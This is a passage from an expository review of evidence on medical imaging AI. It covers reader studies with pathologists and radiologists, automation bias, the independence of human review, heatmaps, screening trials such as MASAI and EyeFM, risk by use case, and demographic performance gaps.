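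More computation did not reliably help either. Measuring disagreement among five separately trained classifiers was worse at ranking errors than the simplest method in all nine combinations of disease and model. The five classifiers shared one frozen encoder, so they may have made many of the same mistakes. Tchokponhoue and colleagues instead combined five different encoders.

These shares are probably optimistic, because the 5% cut-off was found on the test photographs themselves. They also give false alarms and missed disease equal weight, which a screening programme wouldn't do. A clinic would have to test a referral method on its own patients, separately for each disease.

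### Pathologists working with AI

Referring difficult cases to a doctor improves accuracy only if the doctor does better on them than the model. In many hospitals, a doctor also reviews the model's confident answers. Both arrangements depend on how well doctors perform when they can see the model's answer.

The first reader study on tumour grading was encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020) had 14 pathologists and trainees grade 100 biopsies on their own and again later with help from a task-specific model. Their median agreement with three specialists (weighted kappa) rose from 0.799 to 0.872, slightly above the model's 0.854. Nine of the ten readers who had initially scored below the model improved, but none of the four who had scored above it did. The assisted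 reading always came second, and all the biopsies came from one hospital. The kappas also include benign tissue, so the gain for grading cancers alone is unclear.

Recent studies are larger. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested PulmoFoundation, a version of Virchow2 trained further on lung tissue. Eight pathologists read 658 cases twice, once with the model's answer and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the model's answer and 91.7% with it. The gain was 12.5 percentage points for junior pathologists and 4.4 points for senior ones. The tasks covered tumour type, origin and malignancy, but not grade. All eight pathologists worked at a hospital that had supplied training data.

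The best evidence on prostate grading in everyday practice comes from three English hospitals. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) studied Paige Prostate, a commercial system, in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. Some of the researchers worked for the system's maker. In one phase, pathologists at two of the hospitals recorded their own report before they saw the system's output, and a second pathologist reviewed certain disagreements. This changed the report for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected treatment.

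Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the grade. In ten of these, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's first grade nor the system's. For two patients, the pathologist had chosen grade 3 and the system grade 4, but the final grade was 2. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from prompting a second person to look, rather than from the system's grade being right.

### Automation bias

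Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results of the best-known experiment on this bias in medical imaging, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

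| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience gave more protection. Nine readers examined brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The study had only three readers at each level, so it doesn't show that experts are unaffected by the AI's false marks.

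*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that is closer to grading because it involves judging an amount by eye. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with a real AI system. One common genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the team checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%.

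On average, experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI. But in the 67 cases where an expert followed the AI across the 25% line, the change corrected a mistake in 29 and introduced one in 38. Experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55). An expert whose first estimate is 20% and who sees an AI estimate of 40% therefore tends to end up near 30%, on the other side of the line. The same could happen when experts estimate the share of pattern 4 in a tumour, where a 50% line separates grade 2 from grade 3.

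The 38 harmful changes are 7% of all 560 assisted estimates. This understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the AI was right for many of the 560. In half of the readings, the experts had only ten seconds. Harmful changes were no more frequent in these readings, but the estimates they produced were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 in the other readings.

### When is human review independent?

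Developers often present human review as what makes an imperfect model acceptable. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, for example, rules out autonomous use of its prostate model because of false alarms and overgrading, and leaves the final grade to the pathologist. This works if the pathologist notices the model's errors, but a joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether doctors and AI tools catch each other's errors.

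Guo and colleagues' trial shows two reasons for this doubt. PulmoFoundation was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those. In 93, they gave the same wrong answer as the model. The first reason is automation bias, which explains 12 of the 93, where the pathologist had been right when working alone. Pathologists working alone had been right in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they gave up at least 31% of their correct diagnoses for the model's wrong answer. The second reason is that pathologists often misdiagnose the same cases as the model even without seeing its answer, as they had in the other 81.

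But in the other 81 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Pathologists working alone made errors in 16.8% of all readings, so if their errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have been wrong in about 20 of these 120. They were wrong in at least 81, presumably because the same cases are hard for both. So pathologists would have missed at least two-thirds of the model's errors even without seeing its answers. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) examines how AI may also make such mistakes harder to correct by seeming to confirm them.

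A review is therefore more independent if the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the model's. Browning and colleagues did this, but it took so much time that the third hospital completed only 11 cases before abandoning that phase. Even then, the diagnosis may not be fully independent. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area and would normally have ordered an extra stain, but reported the case as benign knowing that the AI would check the slide next. The AI flagged the area, and the stain showed cancer. If the AI had missed it, the cancer might have gone unreported.

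In the study's last phase, pathologists could see the AI's output at any time. They ordered fewer extra stains at all three hospitals, and one hospital issued reports about 30 hours sooner on average. These savings give hospitals a reason to prefer this arrangement, even though it makes the pathologists' judgement less independent of the AI.

Doctors who expect to agree with a system may review its output only as a formality. PulmoFoundation was wrong about once in 44 readings, so a busy pathologist who checked it carefully would rarely find an error. The pathologists in the English study considered a negative result the system's most useful output because it supported a benign diagnosis. But in the phase with locked reports, the system found nothing suspicious in 54 cases, and 11 of these were not benign. Nine had a few abnormal glands that were not enough for a diagnosis, and two had cancer.

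*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes three ways to use AI in breast screening: it can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, sort the mammograms by risk, or give advice while a radiologist reads. Advice during reading interacts most with the radiologist's judgement. Replacing one radiologist with AI leaves the first human opinion unaffected but provides one fewer human opinion. Sorting can influence radiologists even if they see no answer from the AI, because they may judge images differently when they know that a batch contains more cancers than usual.

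Human review seems to improve accuracy on average, particularly for less experienced doctors. But it does not make a weak grading model safe, because doctors make many of the same errors as the model and accept some of its other errors. If a hospital refers uncertain slides to pathologists, it would be sensible to hide the model's grade until the pathologist has recorded one. The hospital should also have pathologists grade a random sample of the slides the model was confident about, again without seeing its grade, because otherwise nobody may notice the errors among them.

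### Do heatmaps help doctors to notice errors?

Many systems show a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Doctors are meant to use it to spot when a model relied on the wrong part of the image, and to distrust the answer if so. This works only if the heatmap is accurate. Sulman and colleagues tested several kinds of heatmap on 81 eye photographs in which experts had outlined the damage. One kind, based on RETFound's attention, had its brightest point inside a damaged area only 12.3% of the time, worse than a random map. These maps could easily have seemed trustworthy, because they hardly changed when the team slightly altered the photographs. With the same model, a different technique put the brightest point inside a damaged area 81.5% of the time.

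Even an accurate heatmap may not reveal a wrong grade. If a model confuses 3+4 with 4+3, the map highlights the tumour either way, and the pathologist still has to judge how much of it is pattern 4. An overlay that marks each gland as pattern 3 or pattern 4 gives the pathologist something more specific to check. Readers in a study by Bulten and colleagues found such an overlay the most useful part of the AI's output and the overall grade the least useful. However, Bulten and colleagues did not test whether the overlay helped readers spot the model's errors.

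The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment could see which cells the AI had detected and example images meant to explain its reasoning, but they still made 38 new mistakes by following it. The experiment had no comparison group that saw only the number, so it cannot show whether the explanations reduced such mistakes or encouraged them. Changing doctors' attitudes may not be enough either. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, giving radiologists different messages about AI made no significant difference to their errors.

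Guo and colleagues suggest testing whether doctors judge a model's answers better when they also see its uncertainty. For example, if a model reports grade 2 but shows a sizeable probability of grade 3, the pathologist might look more closely at the doubtful glands.

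## What have trials of AI in screening shown?

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

MASAI used Transpara, a commercial system that is not a foundation model. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that its makers developed it to find cancer on mammograms, using more than 200,000 breast examinations. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, an older type of image model that includes the ResNets.

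There is much less trial evidence for foundation models. AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*, a summary of a review, notes that nearly all such models for eye disease lack prospective validation, which tests a model on patients as they arrive rather than on stored images.

### How MASAI used AI

Lång and colleagues describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated the scale so that each score would go to about a tenth of examinations.
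2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, but only after a first look without them.
4. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. In difficult cases, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman.

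A radiologist read every examination, and the AI could not clear or recall anyone by itself. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which radiologists then read in the usual way.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures on recalls, readings and cancers found at screening come from an earlier paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

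| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

### What non-inferiority means here

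MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that reading with AI is not worse than the usual reading by more than a preset margin. The team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account how much work the AI might save. At the control group's rate, this would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. People who give less weight to radiologists' time might want a narrower margin.

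The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Reading with AI was non-inferior because the upper end is below the margin of 1.20. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, calls the 12% fall non-significant.

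The AI group's higher sensitivity also needs caution, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (roughly 82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have appeared later, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would do them no good.

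The types of cancer found suggest that many of the extra detections were worthwhile. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet grown into surrounding tissue, but no more of the low-grade ones, which are least likely to become dangerous. Longer follow-up is needed to tell how many of the women benefited.

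The radiologists knew the risk score when they started reading, so automation bias may have affected them. The trial could not measure this effect separately, but any cancers they missed because of it would count in the AI group's results.

However, all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and 16 radiologists at a single centre read them. Only those with more than two years of experience in breast imaging could read alone. The trial therefore gives little indication of what would happen with other machines or less experienced readers.

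### Other ways to use AI with mammograms

Other studies have tested commercial mammography products, again not foundation models, in different roles. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, describes two of them. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But radiologists also read all the mammograms, so no woman's screening result depended on the AI alone. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it.

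The review averages the results of MASAI and these two studies but advises against using the average, because the studies tested different uses of AI: replacing a radiologist, deciding how many radiologists should read a scan, and advising the only reader. A good result for one use doesn't establish that another is safe.

The largest study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women in the German screening programme. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. In Denmark's programme, detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These results agree with MASAI's, but neither the German nor the Danish study randomised women, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gains.

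### EyeFM: a foundation model that advises eye doctors

EyeFM is a foundation model for eye disease, pretrained on 14.5 million eye images of five types, paired with clinical text. *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2025) reports a randomised trial of it. At one centre in China, 668 people at high risk of retinal disease each saw one of 16 ophthalmologists, eight of whom worked with EyeFM and eight without it.

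| | With EyeFM | Without EyeFM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral decision | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| Participants who followed advice on self-management | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Participants who followed referral advice | 33.7% | 20.2% |

An ophthalmologist made the decision in both groups, so the trial shows how well doctors did with the model's help but not how well the model would have done unchecked. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) mentions an analysis in which EyeFM was better at finding abnormalities, while the ophthalmologists were better at confirming that an eye was normal. Without the doctors, the model might have sent many people with healthy eyes to a specialist.

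To test autonomous screening, researchers have to evaluate the model's own answers. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* tested AEYE-DS, a commercial product for diabetic eye disease, in this way. Three expert readers classified the patients without seeing the product's answers, and the researchers compared those answers with the readers' majority verdict.

The gains with EyeFM are large, but with only eight ophthalmologists in each group, one group may have been more skilled by chance. The rate of correct referral decisions also doesn't separate missed disease from unnecessary referrals. The benefit to patients is still uncertain, because even in the EyeFM group only about a third of patients followed the referral advice, and Ashraf and colleagues note that the trial did not measure long-term effects on eyesight.

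An earlier system from the same group combined image analysis with a language model to help family doctors. According to *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology*, the doctors' accuracy in identifying diabetic eye disease that needed referral rose from 81.0% to 92.3%. Doctors with the least training in reading eye images may therefore gain the most from help, but the EyeFM trial included only ophthalmologists.

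### RETFound on photographs from Shanghai

Some earlier evidence on foundation models comes from stored photographs. In *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RETFound on photographs from a community screening programme in Shanghai. They compared the fine-tuned model with two commercial products, S and Y, on 1,890 photographs from the same programme.

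| | RETFound | Product S | Product Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, diabetic retinopathy | 95.3% | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| Sensitivity, age-related macular degeneration | 76.0% | 61.3% | 59.2% |
| Sensitivity, damage from severe short-sightedness | 100% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| Specificity | 92.5% | 77.7% | 73.6% |

The comparison favours RETFound, because only RETFound was trained on this programme's photographs. Staff often took these photographs in lit rooms without widening the pupil, so many were blurred or badly exposed. The commercial products had typically been trained on better photographs taken in clinics.

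The team also trained a version of RETFound on public collections from elsewhere, to detect only diabetic retinopathy, and tested it on the Shanghai photographs. Its sensitivity was 82.8% and its specificity 78.5%, only slightly better than product S. This suggests that most of RETFound's advantage in the table probably came from training on local photographs, although the two versions had somewhat different tasks.

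The second experiment also compared RETFound with two convolutional networks trained on the same public collections. The three models performed about equally well on those collections. On the unfamiliar photographs from Shanghai, the sum of sensitivity and specificity fell by 18 percentage points for RETFound and by 25 and 28 points for the convolutional networks. RETFound still missed 58 of 337 eyes with diabetic retinopathy.

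The team also estimated the net benefit of screening a hypothetical 100,000 people, and it was higher with RETFound than with either product. But nobody in the study used the model to screen patients, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would follow the model's results or how many photographs staff would have to retake.

### A retinal scan as a second check

Diabetic macular oedema is a swelling at the centre of the retina. Retinal photographs are flat and show it only indirectly, so screening programmes that rely on them refer many people who don't have it. An OCT scan shows the swelling in cross-section. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong built an AI system to read OCT scans for this one disease, which makes it task-specific, unlike a general model such as RETFound. *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-stage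 test of the system.

The first was a silent test on 603 patients, in which the system read scans without influencing anyone's care. Its sensitivity was 98.8% and its specificity was 90.7%. It rejected 7.2% of the scans as unreadable and classified 4.4% of the readable ones as uncertain.

The second stage was a randomised trial with 276 people whose photographs had suggested the disease. In the control group, all 139 people went to a specialist, and 96 (69.1%) did not have it. In the other group, the AI read an OCT scan first. According to the university, CUHK, the system classified 39 of the 137 people as positive and 17 as uncertain, and ophthalmologists decided on the unclear cases. Of the 54 people referred, 41 had the disease and 13 (24.1%) did not.

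All participants saw a specialist, including those who would not normally have been referred, so the team could check for missed cases. It found none, but only 41 participants had the disease, so the pathway could still miss up to about 9% of cases in the long run. Referring uncertain cases seems to have helped, because the system called only 39 people positive, so at least two of the 41 probably came from the uncertain group.

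The trial's control group had no OCT scan before referral, so the fall in unnecessary referrals comes from the scan and the AI together. A trained person reading the scans might have achieved much the same, so the trial does not show that AI reads them better than people do. AI would still be valuable where there are too few trained readers.

*Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Xi, 2026) tested a different task-specific model in a Vietnamese screening programme. The model read scans from 753 people as they came in, with a reported sensitivity of 91.8% and specificity of 93.1%, and 64 uncertain cases were passed to ophthalmologists. None of the scans used to develop or test the model beforehand came from Vietnam, so this was a demanding test of whether it works in a new country.

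### Eight products in one English programme

Trials usually test one system, so they can't help a screening programme choose between several. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) compared eight commercial products for detecting diabetic eye disease, using 1.2 million photographs from the diabetic eye screening programme in north-east London. The published accounts do not describe any of the eight as a foundation model. The researchers had invited 25 companies, according to AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025), and those with weaker products may have been more likely to decline.

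A 2026 review in the magazine *Retinal Physician* gives the results for about 200,000 screening visits. The AI products found between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most advanced form of the disease, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Human graders, who normally do the first reading of the photographs, found 96.4% of these cases. Each product's results varied little with patients' age, sex or ethnicity.

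The products differed far more in their false alarms. Among people with no visible disease, the best product flagged 4.3% and the worst 61.4%. In the planned procedure, human graders would check every positive result and a sample of the negative ones. The best product would remove 77% of visits from the graders' workload, and the worst 26%. For all disease that needs referral, the lowest sensitivity was 83.7%, just below the 85% that the English programme requires of human graders.

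A similar comparison in the United States had worse results. Seven products read photographs from 23,724 veterans, and their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from London, because the products, the photographs and the definition of disease may all have differed. They do show that a company's own test results are a poor substitute for testing the product on photographs from the programme that will use it.

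Tests on stored photographs also miss practical problems. When a deep learning system read photographs on the spot in Thailand, it rejected 8% to 39% of them, partly because of poor lighting, and matched specialists on the rest. But an immediate answer can have benefits that accuracy figures don't measure. In a randomised trial with young people who had diabetes, everyone offered AI screening at their usual clinic completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

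### What carries over to foundation models?

A hospital could replace Transpara with a foundation model and keep the rest of the MASAI procedure. Many of the safeguards in these studies do not depend on how a model was trained. Two radiologists can take over when the software fails, doctors can decide on uncertain scans, and human graders can re-read a sample of negative results.

The safety of the MASAI procedure depends partly on the accuracy of its AI, Transpara, which a foundation model cannot be assumed to match. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers found at screening. In MASAI, then, only about 10 to 13 of every 100 such cancers would have scored lower and depended on a single radiologist. If a foundation model put only 70 of the 100 in its top tenth, 30 would depend on a single radiologist, and MASAI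 does not show that this would be safe. The London results show that real products can also differ in the same role, as the saving in work varied threefold across the eight products.

The same caution applies to different versions of the same foundation model. RETFound's results in Shanghai changed considerably with the photographs used to fine-tune it, so a clinic that adapts RETFound to its own patients can't rely on either set of figures. The clinic could first run a silent test like the one in Hong Kong, which puts no patient at risk.

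Even the procedure used in MASAI may not suit another country. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* that in the United States one radiologist usually reads each examination, women attend every year, and many clinics use tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast. Most of the work that MASAI saved was second readings, which American clinics usually don't do.

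## What makes a screening use low-risk?

Further tests correct most false alarms in screening, so people often consider it a low-risk use of AI. But those tests reach only people who test positive, and in most programmes nearly everyone tests negative.

### The same accuracy in two settings

Suppose 100,000 women attend breast screening, 0.7% of them have cancer, and reading with AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%, close to the MASAI figures. The table compares this with 100,000 biopsies, half of them malignant, read with the same sensitivity and specificity.

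| | Screening (0.7% have cancer) | Biopsies (50% malignant) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 560 | 40,000 |
| Cancers missed | 140 | 10,000 |
| False alarms | About 1,490 | 750 |
| Correct negatives | About 97,810 | 49,250 |
| Share of positives that are right | 27% | 98% |
| Share of negatives that are wrong | 0.14% (1 in 700) | 17% (1 in 6) |

The last row follows from

share of negatives that are wrong = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

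where p is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Only p differs between the two columns.

A negative result is therefore quite reassuring, but mainly because few of the women screened have cancer. If a programme sent every woman a negative result without looking at her mammogram, only 1 in 143 of those results would be wrong. A company could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of its product's negative results are correct even if the product missed one cancer in five.

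A lower decision threshold would reduce the misses but cause more false alarms. *Evidential Reasoning Advances Interpretable Real-World Disease Screening* (Lian, Zhou and Qin, 2026) measured this trade-off for EviScreen, a screening system built on foundation models. On one outside collection of eye photographs, EviScreen's specificity was 94.7% at a sensitivity of 95%, and 91.6% at a sensitivity of 99%. If those figures held for the 100,000 women, moving from 95% to 99% sensitivity would find 28 more cancers and cause about 3,100 more false alarms.

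### What a mistake sets off

The harm from a mistake depends on how the result is used. The table lists these uses roughly from least to most serious.

| Use | A false alarm means | A miss means |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering a worklist | A healthy patient's image moves up the queue | A sick patient waits longer for a reading |
| Adding a second reader | A doctor looks again, and may order a needless test | The usual reading still takes place, but the AI may have falsely reassured the doctor |
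| Choosing extra stains | The laboratory does an unnecessary stain | A pathologist may report cancer as benign |
| Referring a patient | An unnecessary appointment or biopsy | The patient may wait until the next screening round |
| Clearing a patient with no human reading | A doctor reads a normal image | Nobody looks at the image |

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a worklist pilot at a Singapore clinic. Radiologists reported chest X-rays on the same day if the AI called them abnormal, and by the next day if it called them normal. A miss delayed the report by about a day. But the clinic's doctors could act on a "normal" result before the report arrived, so the AI did slightly more than set the order of reporting. The same system would be riskier at a hospital where images wait weeks for a radiologist.

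ChestLink is a commercial product meant to clear normal chest X-rays without a human reading them. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), while radiologists' reports had identified 72.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. In another test, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the software classified 9,821 X-rays as normal. Clinicians had reported abnormalities on 426 of them, and 15 of those had clinically significant abnormalities, about 1 in 650 of the X-rays classified as normal.

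These are good results, but the number of misses depends on who is X-rayed. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites studies in which 1% to 20% of chest X-rays were abnormal. At a sensitivity of 99.1%, the software would miss about 1 abnormal image per 10,000 X-rays if 1% were abnormal, and 18 if 20% were.

### Extra stains for doubtful prostate biopsies

Choosing extra stains is part of cancer diagnosis, but it is a more limited task. When a pathologist can't tell whether a few prostate glands are cancerous, the laboratory can cut another section and apply antibodies that mark basal cells (immunohistochemistry). Basal cells surround benign glands and are nearly always absent from cancerous ones. The stain costs money and delays the report, and the tissue often turns out to be benign.

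*Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* tested whether the Karolinska group's task-specific grading model could identify unnecessary stains. Pathologists had ordered the stain for all 510 slides, which came from Norway, France and Switzerland. The team calculated what would have happened if pathologists had ordered it only when the model's probability of cancer exceeded a threshold.

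| | Norway | France | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides (of which malignant) | 234 (105) | 112 (46) | 164 (99) |
| Cancer slides missed, threshold 50% | 9 (8.6%) | 3 (6.5%) | 10 (10.1%) |
| Stains saved, threshold 50% | 55% | 59% | 39% |
| Cancer slides missed, threshold 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stains saved, threshold 1% | 44.4% | 42.0% | 20.7% |

About half of the slides contained cancer, as in the biopsy column of the first table. At the 50% threshold, 22 of the 259 negative answers were wrong, or about 1 in 12. In the screening example, where cancer is rarer, about 1 negative answer in 1,500 would be wrong with the same sensitivity and specificity.

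Two pathologists reviewed the 22 missed slides and found at most a minimal amount of low-grade cancer in 18 of them. But three showed high-grade cancer in crushed or folded tissue, and the model had given each a probability below 10%. The pathologists thought a colleague would be very unlikely to miss these three cancers. The stakes are limited mainly because a pathologist has already examined the slide and can order the stain regardless of the model's output.

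This use still carries some risk, because a false negative means skipping the stain that would have exposed the mistake. A false alarm leads to a stain, which corrects it. Even with no misses among 250 cancer slides, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.2%. The team also tried several thresholds on the same slides, so a 1% threshold may not be as safe in another laboratory.

The threshold doesn't transfer to other models either. Both foundation models look much worse than the task-specific model at 1%, where UNI would have saved 25.6%, 0% and 4.3% of the stains at the three sites, and Virchow2 27.8%, 9.8% and 13.4%. Virchow2 comes much closer at a threshold of 10%, where it would have saved 192 stains and missed one grade 1 cancer, while the task-specific model saved 185 at 1% and missed none.

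### Why misses stay hidden

In the screening example, the 140 missed cancers are among 97,950 negative results. If radiologists re-read a random sample of 1,000 of those mammograms, it would contain about 1.4 missed cancers on average, or 2.1 if sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%. That difference is too small to detect in a sample of this size, and some of the cancers may not be visible on the mammogram.

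The number of cancers found gives a faster warning. It would drop from 560 to 490, more than chance would usually explain. But the programme has to know how many cancers to expect, and the total would hardly change if the fault affected only a small group of women. Counting interval cancers is more reliable, but takes a year or more.

A fault in a shared model also affects far more people than one doctor's weakness. Suppose 20 radiologists each read 5,000 of the mammograms, and the sensitivity of one of them falls from 80% to 60%. That radiologist misses 7 more cancers. A model that reads all 100,000 misses 140 more if its sensitivity falls by the same amount. A new scanner alone could cause such a fall, as the earlier test on biopsies from Stavanger suggests. A second copy of the model would miss the same cancers, whereas a second radiologist might catch some that a colleague missed.

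Missed cases can also get into training data, because the hospital records those patients as healthy. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) simulated this by relabelling a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. If a model could not easily recognise the group from the images (an AUC below 0.9), the false labels did no significant harm, because the model could still learn the disease from everyone else. The easier the group was to recognise, the more accuracy fell for that group.

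Some patient groups are easy to recognise from tissue slides. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* predicted sex with an average AUC of 0.83 across 19 organs, and 0.97 for the stomach. The averages were lower for age group (0.73) and self-reported race (0.66).

### How an average hides a group

Suppose 70 of the 700 women with cancer belong to a minority group, and the model finds 37 of their cancers and 523 of the other 630. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but the model misses 47% of the cancers in the minority group and 17% of the rest.

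The broadest evidence on such gaps comes from chest X-rays. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings on each of nine frozen encoders, some medical and some general, which gave 117 models. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to find 80% of positive cases in a separate set of images.

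Two American hospitals had recorded patients' race. None of the 117 models showed a significant difference in AUC between race groups at either hospital. But false alarm rates differed significantly between the groups in 107 models at the first hospital and in 54 at the second. At the first hospital, the typical model gave 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in the group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At the second, the gap was 6.

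Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more misses. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model raised false alarms on 13 of 100 X-rays of Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 of 100 X-rays of White patients. It detected the finding in 50 of 100 and 70 of 100 respectively. This resembles the earlier example of a scanner that lowered every probability but left the ranking unchanged. The 20-point gap in detection needs caution, though, because overall differences in sensitivity between race groups were not significant within either hospital.

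The choice of encoder made little difference to the gap in false alarms. The gap was about as large when Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each race group, and even when they used an encoder with random weights. They suggest checking the threshold in each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether separate thresholds work. Separate thresholds would not be enough for age, because the AUC also differed between age groups in 64 of the 117 models.

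The pattern also fits an earlier study of CheXzero, a foundation model that learned from chest X-rays and their reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists on 666 X-rays, but its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did. On a larger collection, it more often gave a false all-clear to women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40. Groups with more false all-clears had fewer false alarms, which suggests that the shared threshold was at least part of the problem.

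Pathology models show similar gaps between patient groups. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes a Harvard test of four models on 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the tasks. For example, the models were less accurate at distinguishing types of breast cancer in younger patients. A training method that emphasises differences between cancers and downplays differences between demographic groups reduced the disparities by about 88%.

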